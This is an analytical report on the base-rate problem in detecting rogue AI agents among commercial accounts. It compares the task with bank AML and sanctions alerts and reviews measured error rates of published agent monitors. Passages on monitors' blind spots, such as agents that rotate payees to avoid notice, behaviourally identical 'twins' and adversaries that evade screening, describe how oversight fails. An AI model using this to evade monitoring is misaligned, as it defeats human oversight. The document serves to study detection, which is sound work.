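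Even security researchers still overlook base rates. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged that the base-rate fallacy was clearly present in 10% of them. Its example is a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate, where there is one attack for every 100 harmless events. The detector produces 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones, even though it looks excellent on the usual graph of recall against false-positive rate.

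### Scoring the same accounts again

So far the detector has scored each account once. A real monitor would score accounts repeatedly, because an account that looks harmless in January may not look harmless in June. Each extra round is another chance to flag a lawful account, while the number of rogue accounts stays the same.

The next table assumes a false-positive rate of 0.001% each time the detector scores an account or a payment. It also assumes that each lawful account makes 10 payments a month, that no new rogue accounts open during the year, and that the detector's results are independent. Precision here counts a rogue account once, however many times the detector flags it.

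| What the firm scores | Scores in a year | False alerts in a year | Rogue accounts found | Precision | Highest rate for 4% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each account, once | 10 million | 100 | 8 | 7.4% | 19 per million |
| Each account, monthly | 120 million | 1,200 | 10 | 0.8% | 2 per million |
| Each payment | 1.2 billion | 12,000 | 10 | 0.08% | 0.2 per million |

Scoring accounts every month improves recall. The detector finds eight rogue accounts in the first month, one or two more in the second, and probably the last one by the third. After that, its roughly 100 alerts a month are all false until a new rogue account opens.

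The effect is much worse at higher error rates. If the detector has a 1% chance of flagging each lawful payment, a customer who makes 120 payments in a year has about a 30% chance (0.99¹²⁰) of avoiding a flag. The firm would flag the other 70% of lawful accounts, roughly seven million, at least once.

Counting flagged payments instead of flagged accounts can hide the problem. Suppose that each rogue account makes 1,000 payments a month and the firm leaves all ten open for the first month. At 80% recall, the detector flags 8,000 of their payments and about 1,000 lawful ones, so its precision, counted by payment, is 89%. But the 8,000 correct flags come from only ten accounts, while the 1,000 false ones come from almost as many customers. A firm could therefore reduce false alarms by ignoring accounts with only one flag, but only if individual rogue payments look suspicious, and a payment for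 computing power probably doesn't.

Assuming that each result is independent makes repeated checks look worse than they would be. A lawful agent that buys data all night will probably do so every month, and the detector will probably flag it every month. In the extreme case, the same 100 lawful accounts cause all the false alerts, and the firm can suppress the repeats once reviewers have cleared those accounts. Repeated checks then add little review work, but they also do little to find the two rogue accounts that the detector missed the first time, because those accounts will keep looking harmless. Real results would fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and a firm could find out where by counting how many of each month's alerts concern accounts it has already cleared.

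Network security shows how many false alarms a monitor can raise when it scores very small units. Erbacher considered a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets (the small units in which networks carry data) an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, close to the best rate researchers had reported, would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst reviewed 12 alarms an hour, about 37,000 analysts would have to be on duty at any moment to review them all.

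### Alerts about ordinary crime

The calculations above treat all accounts that are not rogue as equally likely to trigger an alert. Criminals' accounts would trigger alerts far more often than others, since they hide their owners, move money quickly and open in batches, as a rogue AI's accounts might. Suppose, as before, that fraudsters run 0.1% of agent accounts, or 10,000. Suppose also that the detector flags 80% of these because it cannot distinguish them from a rogue AI's accounts, and flags only 0.001% of all other accounts that are not rogue.

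| Who runs the account | Accounts | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Fraudsters | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,989,990 | 0.001% | about 100 |
| All | 10 million | | about 8,108 |

Precision falls from 7.4% to 0.1%. Flagging fewer honest customers would not change this. Even if the detector never flagged an honest account, 8 of its 8,008 alerts would concern rogue AI, which is still 0.1%.

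To reach 4% precision, the detector can produce no more than 192 false alerts. Honest accounts produce about 100 of them, which leaves 92 for fraudsters. The detector would have to flag 80% of rogue AIs but fewer than 1% of fraudsters, so it needs some sign that separates the two, beyond general suspicion. Less fraud would ease this requirement but not remove it. If fraudsters ran one account in 10,000, they would still cause 800 alerts, and precision would be about 0.9%.

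Most banks would be happy with this detector, since about 99% of its alerts point to accounts they would want to stop, and the fraud it catches could cover its cost. But a bank could run it for years without learning whether it finds rogue AI. Reviewers who labeled every bad account as fraud would be right 999 times in 1,000, and they would record the eight rogue accounts as fraud too. An increase in recorded fraud would then give no information about the number of rogue AIs.

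### The same argument in computer security

Computer-security researchers faced the same problem with software that detects break-ins. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for such software. He credits the idea for his approach to Matthews's publications from 1996 and 1997. In 2000 he published a longer version that compared the required false-positive rate with the results of real detectors.

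His example is a small site with a few dozen computers and a couple of dozen users. He assumes it records about a million log entries a day and suffers two attempted break-ins a day. He estimates that each attempt affects about ten entries, based on an earlier study of the traces break-ins leave. So 20 entries in a million belong to an attack, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, must respond to the alarms.

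Axelsson uses the formula above for precision, which he calls the "Bayesian detection rate". With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches every attack has a precision of about 66%, and one that catches 70% has a precision of about 58%. He groups each day's log entries into 100,000 events of ten entries each, so this rate means about one false alarm a day. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, for a precision of about 2%. Axelsson concludes that the false-positive rate must be around 1 in 100,000 per event or lower, because he expects an officer to ignore alarms that are mostly wrong, even if there are few enough to check.

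In 1999 Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach such a rate and still catch half of the attacks. The evidence he collected for the 2000 version was more mixed. Detectors that look for unusual behaviour had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. A few others came close to the target, including the best system in a large test for the US military's research agency. But he suspected that the harmless traffic in that test was too similar to the traffic the developers had used to train their systems.

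The standard example is harder than his partly because its base rate is 20 times lower. A detector with 70% recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 has a precision of 58% at his site and 6.5% among the 10 million agent accounts. To reach 58% among the agent accounts, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2 million. His site also has real break-ins every day, so it could eventually measure its base rate and notice if the detector stopped working. A firm looking for rogue accounts might wait years for its first confirmed case.

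Agent accounts may be easier to judge in another respect. Axelsson treats an attack as a brief event that leaves ten log entries, and admits that this suits some intruders better than others. Someone who uses a stolen login for weeks leaves a much longer trail. An AI that runs an account for months is more like this second intruder, so a detector might have hundreds of payments to judge it by. Axelsson's figure of 1 in 100,000 is therefore no guide to what detectors of rogue accounts can achieve. His formula still applies, and the tolerable false-positive rate still depends on how rare the target is.

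Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, dispute that attacks are rare, because the internet is full of automated scans for vulnerable machines. On one day, 138 outside computers made about 8 million attempts to connect to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. If scans count as attacks, attacks are common and the base-rate problem largely disappears. A payment firm could similarly count detecting fraud as a success, but that would change the detector's purpose without making the eight rogue accounts any easier to pick out.

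Axelsson also predicted that the problem would get worse, because computers would produce more data and attacks would probably not increase as fast. Two decades later, Erbacher found that most detectors of this kind still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. In the standard example, even a detector with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have to cut its false alarms about 50-fold to reach 4% precision, and 1,250-fold to reach 50%.

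## How banks' alert-to-case ratios compare

In 2017, about 4% of the alerts that large US banks reviewed led to a suspicious activity report (SAR), and the 4% precision target in the tables above comes from that figure. The figure is a weak benchmark because it counts every SAR as a success, whether or not the suspicion was correct, and because it comes from a group that campaigns for banks to file fewer SARs.

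### From alerts to police inquiries

The source is the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 US banks with assets from about $50 billion to over $500 billion. The institute is a research and advocacy group that large banks support. In 2017 the 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Some of them also recorded whether law enforcement came back with questions. At the median bank in this group, it did so for 4% of SARs. (The two figures of 4% measure different things and are equal by chance.)

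*Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), a notice from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects SARs, estimates how much work the reports cause. It relays estimates from 13 banks in the institute's study, which on average filed a SAR in 42% of the cases they opened. Dividing 640,000 SARs by 0.42 gives about 1.5 million cases, or roughly ten alerts per case. This ratio is calculated from two separate answers, and the banks did not count it directly.

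Smaller banks can do much worse. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report to Congress by its audit office, GAO, examined the costs of 11 banks and credit unions. GAO chose them to vary in size and type, and warns that they do not represent banks in general. One was a community bank with $501 million to $600 million in assets.

| | 19 large banks, 2017 | One community bank, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | about 16 million | about 7,000 |
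| Cases opened | about 1.5 million (calculated) | 60 |
| SARs filed | over 640,000 | 9 |
| Alerts per case (calculated) | about 10 | about 117 |
| Alerts per SAR (calculated) | 25 | about 780 |
| Share of cases that ended in a SAR | 42% | 15% (calculated) |

The community bank's software may be worse, or its customers may be more honest, and the ratios alone cannot show which.

The last step, from report to police inquiry, is the hardest to measure. If 4% of alerts lead to a SAR and 4% of SARs lead to an inquiry, then the police follow up about one alert in 625. This estimate is rough because the second 4% is a median across the banks that keep such records. The estimate is similar for alerts about structuring, which means splitting cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. These made up 18% of alerts at the banks that sorted them by type, and 3,545 SARs about structuring drew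 inquiries. If 18% of all 16 million alerts concerned structuring, the police followed up about one in 800 of those alerts.

### How far to trust the 25-to-1 ratio

The ratio probably makes the monitoring software look more accurate than it is. FinCEN notes that the banks counted only money-laundering alerts but included fraud reports among their SARs, so some of the 640,000 SARs did not start from any of the 16 million alerts. Others will have started with an employee's observation or a police request. According to EY's *Rethinking transaction monitoring for AML*, transaction monitoring produced almost 4,500 of the more than 15,000 reports that Swiss firms filed in 2024. If the share were the same at the US banks, their software would have produced about 190,000 SARs, or one for every 83 alerts.

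A bank can combine several alerts into one case, and FinCEN adds that several cases can lead to a single SAR. The share of alerts that contributed to a report may therefore be higher than one in 25.

The institute also has an interest in the result. Its general counsel told a House subcommittee that most of the reports banks file have limited value for law enforcement (Court, 2026, *Testimony of John Court*). He said banks over-report because they face penalties for omissions, and he asked for higher reporting thresholds. A low rate of police follow-up supports his case.

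There is no sign that the institute distorted its numbers, and FinCEN used the 42% in its own estimates. GAO, which has no stake in the result, found a far lower yield at the community bank it examined. The 4% follow-up figure covers only inquiries that banks received and recorded. An investigator who reads a SAR in FinCEN's database doesn't have to tell the bank that filed it, so the police must use more than 4% of SARs in some way.

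### European banks

The consultancy EY (2018) interviewed banks in Europe and the Middle East in late 2017, mostly about their European operations. It asked what became of their money-laundering alerts and split the answers by type of business. The last column of the table is calculated by counting every alert worth investigating as a case.

| Type of business | Led to a SAR | Worth investigating, but no SAR | Caused by data errors | Closed at first review | Alerts per case |
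|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail banking | 14% | 9.1% | 1.1% | 75.7% | about 4 |
| Corporate banking | 6% | 10% | 15% | 69% | about 6 |
| Wealth management | 1% | 14% | 0.3% | 84.7% | about 7 |
| Financial markets | 0.2% | 6.2% | 9% | 84.6% | about 16 |

An alert in retail banking was 70 times as likely to lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR) as one from a markets division. EY found that markets divisions commonly went a year without an alert that led to a SAR, and its respondents described rule-based monitoring there as largely ineffective. Those divisions kept their monitors running anyway, so a rogue-AI monitor that found nothing for a year would not be unusual by banking standards.

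The average yield had barely changed since EY's previous survey in 2014. Newer figures are scarce. EY (2024) shifted its UK survey from true-positive rates to how banks are changing their monitoring. EY (2025) reports that Nordic banks still struggle with high false-positive rates and expect more alerts over the next two years, although most are replacing fixed rules with more advanced models or plan to do so.

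### The "90 to 95% false positives" claim

People who sell or write about monitoring software often say that 90% to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false. *Swedish Financial Sector Struggles To Harness AI Amid Skills Shortage*, a 2025 press release from the consultancy Advisense, gives a range of 85% to 95%. Biometric Update's *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator's problem* uses the 95% figure in its headline. The origin of the claim is unclear, and it does not match any one survey.

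The share of alerts that are false depends on what counts as false. If every alert that does not lead to a SAR is false, the share is 96% for the 19 US banks, 86% for EY's retail banks, 99.8% for its markets divisions and 99.9% for GAO's community bank. If only the alerts that a first reviewer closes are false, the share in EY's survey is between 69% and 85%. "90 to 95%" is a fair summary of a wide range, but not a measurement. It is also a share of alerts, not a false-positive rate, so it cannot go into the formula.

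These figures don't measure how much crime the monitors miss. Advisense cites an estimate by Europol, the EU's police agency, that only 1% of all money laundering is stopped. Recall, the share of laundering that the monitors flag, may be higher because flagging laundering is easier than stopping it, but nothing in the banks' record supports the 80% that the standard example assumes.

### What happens to the reports

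Court objects to the rule that a bank must report a transaction for which it finds no lawful purpose, because this makes the bank responsible for finding one. A bank sees only payments and whatever the customer tells it. It cannot search a house or compel a witness, and it may never learn whether its suspicion was right.

The number of SARs also depends on the reporting rules. According to GAO, FinCEN calculated that doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut SARs by 21% in 2018. A cut of that size would lower the large banks' yield from 4% to about 3.2% even if their detectors stayed the same. In October 2025 FinCEN told banks that cash activity near the reporting limit does not by itself require a SAR, so future yields may not be comparable with those from 2017.

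European authorities use only a small share of the reports they receive. SecurityBrief UK relays figures for three countries from a study that ThetaRay, a seller of monitoring software, published:

- In the Netherlands, less than 3.5% of the 3.48 million reports from 2024 turned out to be suspicious. Dutch firms must report transactions that are merely unusual, and a government unit decides which are suspicious, so a low share is partly built into the system.
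- The French unit regarded about 5% of reports as actionable.
- In Germany, law enforcement investigated only 15% of reports, and 95% of the cases passed on did not end in a prosecution.

The German figures start from reports, so they leave out the alerts that banks closed themselves. If German banks filed one report per 25 alerts, as US banks do, the police would investigate about six alerts in 1,000.

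The number of SARs filed in the US has grown since the institute's survey. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 4.8 million, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. The review also reports that 11.7% of the criminal investigations the US tax agency opened in fiscal 2025 began with a Bank Secrecy Act report, a category that includes both SARs and routine reports of large cash transactions. SARs started 89% of those investigations, or about one in ten of all the criminal investigations the agency opened that year.

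Reports help far more often in investigations that have already begun. In 88.6% of the cases the tax agency opened, at least one report concerned the main subject. FinCEN also says that 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime have a link to a SAR or a cash report.

These percentages are shares of investigations, so they are weak evidence about the typical report. Across the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists, about 20,000 SARs from fiscal 2025 (0.4% of all SARs) concerned people under investigation, or fewer if some reports appear under more than one programme. Including other agencies would raise the figure, but most SARs would still be unconnected to any investigation. Inferring the value of a typical SAR from the share of investigations that use one is a base-rate fallacy, because there are far more reports than investigations.

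A report that nobody follows up can still be useful later. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that over 72% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. They most often found the reports useful for identifying new suspects or expanding an ongoing investigation. According to *Senate Banking Committee Hearing on AML Reform* (2018), a summary by the securities industry group SIFMA, the FBI's Steven D'Antuono told senators that no one can predict which reports will prove useful.

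This later value comes mostly from searches that start with a named suspect. An old SAR about a rogue AI's account would be one of millions of reports in the database, but it could be useful in the same way if investigators later found the AI's server or one of its other accounts.

No one can calculate the true precision of banks' alerts, because investigators do not record what each report contributed. Officials told GAO that reports are one of many sources in a case, and the office that supports US federal prosecutors does not track whether a report helped start or support a case. The banks' 4% is therefore a looser measure than the 4% precision in the standard example.

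### Time and staff

Estimates of the work behind a SAR differ by a factor of ten because they cover different stages. In its 2020 notice, FinCEN estimated only the work after a case is prepared, because it had no data on the cost of running monitors, reviewing alerts or preparing cases. It allowed 20 minutes to review a new case and 25 minutes to document a decision not to report.

By 2024 FinCEN estimated that each SAR took 1.98 hours. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) disputed this in a letter, giving a figure of 21.41 hours from a survey of 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Each bank divided the yearly hours of everyone who works on alerts, investigations and filing by the number of SARs it filed, so the figure includes time spent on alerts that did not lead to a SAR. The institute left out reports that concerned only fraud, which other departments usually handle.

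At the banks GAO studied, monitoring and investigating accounted for about 83% of the cost of suspicious activity reporting, and completing and filing the reports accounted for about 7%. The cost per suspicious activity report (SAR) ranged from about $300 to about $18,000. The bank with the lowest cost per SAR mostly reported structuring, which took its staff less than two hours per incident. The bank with the highest filed only two SARs, both about possible fraud against older customers, and each took about 80 hours.

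If a SAR takes 21.41 hours and there are 25 alerts for every SAR, each alert takes roughly 50 minutes on average, including the long investigations that a few alerts lead to. The true average is probably lower, because the count behind the 25 included fraud reports. At the community bank in GAO's report, nine SARs at $4,088 each cost about $37,000, or $5 for each of the bank's 7,000 alerts, so staff can have spent only a few minutes on most alerts.

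At 50 minutes per alert, the standard example needs few reviewers. One person could review the 200 alerts from the detector with 4% precision in about a month. The detector with a 1% false-positive rate raises about 100,000 alerts, which would take about 43 full-time reviewers. The 19 banks in the institute's survey handled 160 times that many alerts and had more than 14,000 people working on Bank Secrecy Act compliance.

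Staff numbers are therefore not the main obstacle if each account is scored once. In a year, the 43 reviewers would see eight rogue accounts among 100,000 alerts, so each find would take more than five years of one person's work. They would also have to recognise the rogue accounts. Banks' reviewers have long experience of fraud and money laundering, but nobody has investigated a rogue AI's account.

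### Matching a bank's yield

The false-positive rate at which rogue-AI alerts would match a bank's yield depends on the bank and the outcome counted. The table applies six yields to the standard example, in which the detector finds eight rogue accounts.

| What the yield counts | Share of alerts | False alerts allowed | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARs at European retail banks | 14% | 49 | 5 per million |
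| Cases at 19 large US banks (calculated) | 9.5% | 76 | 8 per million |
| SARs at 19 large US banks | 4% | 192 | 19 per million |
| SARs at European markets divisions | 0.2% | about 4,000 | 400 per million |
| Police inquiries at 19 large US banks (calculated) | 0.16% | about 5,000 | 500 per million |
| SARs at one US community bank | 0.13% | about 6,200 | 620 per million |

Supporters of rogue-AI monitoring could fairly choose the last row as their standard, since regulators accept that bank's monitoring, but even that requires a false-positive rate of about 0.06%. The low yields at the bottom of the table are also a poor target, because banks tolerate them under legal pressure. FinCEN alone imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, while banks face no fines for reviewing too many harmless alerts.

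Banks' own false-positive rates are harder to establish because the calculation needs the number of accounts or customers monitored, and the institute's main results give only the number of alerts. If we assume that the 19 banks had 200 million accounts between them and that each alert concerned a different account, the 15.4 million alerts that did not lead to a SAR would amount to 7.7% of accounts in a year. The rate would be lower in practice because some accounts surely raised several alerts.

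The survey's closest figure to a real denominator is the roughly 2.36 million customers whom banks had already classed as high-risk. At the median bank, roughly 6% of these customers were the subject of a suspicious activity report (SAR), and about 0.3% drew an inquiry from law enforcement. So banks reported nearly 6% of them without receiving a law enforcement inquiry. That is about 3,000 times the limit of 19 false alarms per million for a rogue-AI detector. The comparison is crude, because high-risk customers raise more suspicion than others and a report without an inquiry may still be correct.

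Even if these rates are ten times too high, banks flag honest customers far more often than a rogue-AI monitor could. Banks can tolerate this because suspicious activity is common. Assuming one account per SAR, 640,000 SARs among 200 million accounts means about 3,200 accounts per million have suspicious activity to report, compared with one rogue account per million in the standard example. If a monitor wrongly flagged 7.7% of the 10 million agent accounts, it would raise about 770,000 false alerts to find eight rogue accounts.

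Banks' monitors judge transactions as well as accounts, so their false-positive rate per transaction must be much lower than their rate per account, but it is still higher than 19 per million. To produce 15.4 million false alerts at that rate, the 19 banks would have needed to score 800 billion transactions, nearly three times as many as Visa's network handles in a year.

### Sanctions screening

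Banks' sanctions screening does look for targets as rare as rogue AIs. Banks must not deal with people and organisations under sanctions, so they compare customers and payments with official lists of names. An alert means that two pieces of text look alike. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, stresses in its *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2020) that this is not by itself an indication of sanctions risk. A reviewer then uses further information to decide whether the customer is the listed person.

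In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the median share of true matches was 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, and some banks had no true customer matches. The survey reports the median for "screening wires and customer and related party accounts" but does not explicitly define the denominator.

The figure is probably a share of everything screened, as the wording suggests. If it were a share of alerts, reviewers would have cleared 2.5 million alerts for each true match. The 19 banks had about 915 people working on US sanctions, an average of 48 per bank. If each works 2,000 hours a year, a bank's 48 people could spend a little over two minutes on each of 2.5 million alerts. A bank with one true match a year could just about manage this, but a bank with ten could not.

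On that reading, true matches are 2.5 times rarer among screened items than rogue accounts are in the standard example. But the units differ, because a bank screens each payment separately and the same customer many times. The share of customers under sanctions could therefore be higher than one in 2.5 million.

Sanctions screening shows that governments can make banks search for something this rare. The 19 banks spent about $173 million a year on the screening. It also raises many false alarms, and a US Treasury official told a hearing that these divert attention from more serious threats, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Chief Says Smarter AML Starts With Better Identity*.

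Banks can handle so many false alarms because a reviewer can usually settle each one quickly by comparing the customer with the name, and often the date of birth or address, on the sanctions list. The sanctions authorities have already decided who the targets are. A rogue-AI monitor would have no such list, so a reviewer would have to judge from an account's behaviour whether anyone was in charge of it. A lawful agent with a careless owner could look much the same as one with no owner.

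## What error rates detectors for AI agents have achieved

In published tests, most detectors for misbehaving AI agents wrongly flagged at least about 1% of harmless activity, and some flagged more than a quarter. In the standard example, a detector can wrongly flag only about 19 accounts per million if it is to match large banks' 4% yield, so these rates are at least hundreds of times too high. The comparison is rough because nobody built these detectors to find an AI without an owner, and most of the tests used generated data.

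### Detectors for agents that pay

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) describes the test closest to detecting rogue AI among commercial agents, a benchmark of 20 kinds of abuse by or against agents that spend money. In some, an agent evades its limits, for example by splitting a payment into smaller ones. In others, a genuine seller overcharges the agent, or someone plants instructions that the agent then follows. The benchmark's unit is a session, meaning a sequence of actions by one agent.

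Srivastava and Paul set their detector's threshold using only clean sessions, so that it would send at most 10% of them to review. It flagged 6.5% of 1,821 new clean sessions, and 7.6% and 7.2% in two repeats with newly generated agents and traffic. It caught 44% of all attack sessions, but in eight of the 20 attack classes it flagged attacks no more often than clean sessions.

Overcharging is hard to detect because honest prices also change. In the benchmark, 14.6% of honest purchases cost over 15% more than the quoted price, and catching sellers who add between 15% and 70% would mean refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic. The detector also missed all 27 sessions in which an agent kept changing whom it paid, which a rogue AI might do to avoid notice. Most classes of behavior have only about 30 sessions, so their results have a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

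When Srivastava and Paul let each of seven checks in their detector flag 10% of clean sessions, the checks together flagged 47%. If the checks made mistakes independently, they would flag 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). The measured figure is slightly lower because the checks tend to flag the same sessions. Srivastava and Paul therefore set one threshold on the combined score. A bank that bought seven detectors and reviewed every flag would have the same problem.

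Even the 6.5% false-positive rate leaves out some alerts that would be false alarms in a search for rogue AI. In another 411 sessions, there was no attacker but the agent accidentally paid twice, usually after retrying a failed payment. The detector flagged 410 of these. Srivastava and Paul treat them as useful finds because someone lost money, but an accidental double payment doesn't make an agent rogue. Counting these sessions as not rogue raises the false-positive rate to about 24% (528 of 2,232).

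Both researchers work at Gordon AI, which sells tools of this kind. A vendor has little reason to invent failures in its own detector, although evidence that the problem is hard and that a rival type of tool doesn't solve it could help sales. The bigger weakness is that the sessions are generated, using prices from 1,647 services and statistics from 1,068 real payments. Those payments came from only six agents, one of which made 81.6% of them.

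If the same error rates held for accounts, the detector would raise about 650,000 false alerts in the standard example and find four or five of the ten rogue accounts. About one alert in 148,000 would point to a rogue account.

*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) reports a lower false-positive rate. Ogunsusi, who works on fraud risk at American Express, took about 1.3 million synthetic card payments, assigned 1,422 simulated agents to the customers, and added 12,317 attacks of five kinds. His system, which can approve a payment, reject it or send it for review, rejected or sent for review 1.03% of legitimate payments.

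The system caught every attack in which an agent exceeded its permitted scope or misused its spending authority. This mostly confirms that the rule checks work, since the simulation gives the system each agent's permissions. It caught only 72% of attacks in which someone had taken over a legitimate agent with valid credentials. These attacks are closer to the case of a rogue AI, whose account could also have valid credentials. At the standard base rate, 72% recall and a 1.03% false-positive rate would mean that about one alert in 14,000 was correct. These rates are per payment, so a firm that scored every payment would get more false alerts than one that scored each account once.

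### Monitors that read an agent's work

Monitors for coding agents can read the agent's commands and stated reasons, and they catch more than payment detectors, which have data only on what an agent buys. For *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) had AI models write 9,429 runs in which a coding agent works through a task step by step. In some runs the agent starts doing harm partway through, for example by copying secrets to an outside server or deleting a database. The researchers based the runs on 127 incident patterns, some of which they had seen in real deployments.

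In the best-known setting, a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges whether each step an agent proposes is safe before the agent carries it out. It caught 95.4% of the harmful runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. In 89% of the runs it caught, it raised a flag within three steps of the first harmful step. A monitor with 847 fixed text patterns caught 86% of the harmful runs but flagged 78% of the clean ones. Another, which enforced a list of forbidden actions, flagged 24.1% of harmful runs and 25.0% of clean ones, so its flags did not help distinguish between them.

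The 95.4% and 5.6% figures come from 216 runs that the researchers kept apart from development, not from all 9,429. Of those 216 runs, 108 were clean, and the monitor raised false alarms on six of them. Felicia and colleagues calculate that about 60% of the monitor's alerts would be correct if 8.1% of runs were harmful. They built that share into a larger test set, and it does not measure how often agents misbehave at work.

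If one account in a million were rogue, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce 560,000 false alerts and nine or ten correct ones, so about one alert in 59,000 would be correct. The monitor's likelihood ratio is about 17 in both calculations, and only the base rate has changed, from about one in 12 to one in a million.

Another judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, had a lower false alarm rate. This model, which is built to reason before it answers, caught 88% of the harmful runs and flagged 0.9% of the clean ones. At those rates, about one alert in 10,000 would be right. But the 0.9% comes from a single false alarm in 108 clean runs, so the true rate could be as high as 5%.

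The choice of clean runs mattered even more than the choice of judge. On a second set of 639 clean runs, GPT-4.1-mini flagged 36.4%, and it caught only 62% of the matching harmful runs. Felicia and colleagues explain that these runs came from the templates they had used to develop the detection patterns, which made the clean ones unusually hard for this judge. They regard the 5.6% as the unbiased figure. That may be right for their benchmark, but the gap between the two rates shows that a monitor's false-positive rate can change more than sixfold with the kind of harmless work it checks. Nobody knows which set is more like the work of lawful agents in general.

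Felicia and colleagues call an agent "rogue" when it departs harmfully from its authorised task. All of their agents have a task that someone set, so most would count in this report as faulty rather than rogue. A monitor that catches them may still miss an AI that nobody oversees.

### When behaviour does not show who is in charge

A rogue AI and a lawful agent may do the same things. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, faced a similar problem in detecting AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. These agents connect to an online service and run commands, as do many ordinary programs, including the tools programmers use to install software.

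Their argument rests on what they call a behavioural twin, a program that behaves like an AI agent but isn't one. Such a twin results from taking an agent that sends requests to an AI company's server and replacing that server with one unrelated to AI. The program still starts the same processes and makes connections in the same pattern. A detector that looks only at behaviour receives the same input from both programs, so it must flag both or miss both. To tell them apart, it needs information about identity, such as whose server the program contacts.

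Canale and Soulis tested detection on one Windows computer with 12 simulated agents and nine harmless programs, including three "twins" chosen as a deliberate worst case. Two simple rules based on behaviour each flagged four of the harmless programs, the three twins and a software installation. The broader rule caught 10 of the 12 agents. If its 83% recall and 44% false-positive rate held for accounts, one alert in about 530,000 would be right, but the false-positive rate would be lower on a typical computer.

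The researchers' own detector, which also checks connections against a catalogue of AI services, flagged none of the nine harmless programs and caught all 12 agents in most of its runs. But nine programs are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, and the true rate could still be about 28%. The researchers had corrected an earlier version after it flagged one of the nine.

The experiment compared agents with programs that are not agents, not authorised agents with unauthorised ones. Canale and Soulis argue that authorisation depends on identity and policy rather than behaviour, but they did not measure this. Their twin argument would apply to a company that sets up an agent to sell translations and pay its own hosting bill, then closes without switching the agent off. The agent's payments could be identical before and after the closure, in which case a detector that used only those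 payments could not tell the two periods apart.

How often rogue accounts would behave just like lawful ones is an open question. Canale and Soulis accept that real agents and real automation may differ in timing or volume, and that a better behavioural detector might use the difference. A rogue AI might also reveal itself by hiding its traces or opening many accounts. But if most rogue accounts behaved the same way as lawful ones, any purely behavioural detector would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and an alert would provide almost no evidence about who controlled the account.

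### Real payment data

No published study appears to have tested a detector on labelled payments by real AI agents. Payments made through x402 are public, but they lack labels because, as Ling and colleagues point out, nothing on the blockchain shows who controls a payment.

The closest thing to a real-world test is a system that screens blockchain addresses for financial crime. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale* (Korolev, 2026) describes how Korolev's company scores about 835 million addresses by their place in the network of payments. One part of the system looks for addresses that behave like known criminal ones, and another looks for automated agents. Each threshold is set by ranking all the addresses on a blockchain, so a firm that can review one address in 1,000 flags the top 0.1% and knows in advance how many alerts it will get.

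On Ethereum, the agent part found 98% of about 10,000 known automated addresses when it flagged the top 1%, 79% when it flagged the top 0.1%, and 29% when it flagged the top 0.01%. If it found rogue accounts equally well, flagging the top 0.01% would produce 1,000 alerts in the standard example, and about three would be correct. That share, about one in 350, is the highest of any detector described here.

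This result is also the least similar to the task of detecting rogue AI among commercial agents. The known addresses were mostly trading bots and other automated financial software, so the detector was finding automation, which nearly all agent accounts share. Korolev points out that an address may be automated without being illicit. The test also used all the known addresses, including those used in training, so recall on new ones may be lower. The share of false alerts is unknown because nobody knows how many unlabelled addresses are also automated.

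The criminal part has been checked against events outside Korolev's labels. When it flagged the top 0.1% of addresses, it caught at least one address in each of 40 events, out of 68 hacks, sanctions listings and exchange collapses. Random flagging would have caught fewer than one event. But the scores used each address's whole history, including activity after the event became public, so this does not show that the system would have given a warning in time.

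Korolev also trained eight kinds of simulated adversary, including one that coordinates groups of agents, to move money in an artificial economy. When the adversaries started from randomly chosen addresses, the system's scores for all eight stayed close to the background level. When they started among the 100 highest-scoring addresses, all eight seemed to be detected, but only because of where they had started. A system can therefore do well on known crimes and still fail to detect software that learned its methods elsewhere, as a rogue AI might have.

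### The size of the gap

The table applies each detector's rates to the standard example, counting each session, payment, run, program or address as one account. The rates were measured on the data described above, and the last two columns are calculated.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | False alerts per rogue account found | Cut in false-positive rate needed for 4% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
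| Srivastava and Paul | 44% | 6.5% | 148,000 | 6,200-fold |
| Felicia and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 59,000 | 2,400-fold |
| Ogunsusi, hijacked agents | 72% | 1.03% | 14,000 | 590-fold |
| Felicia and colleagues, o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | 10,000 | 430-fold |
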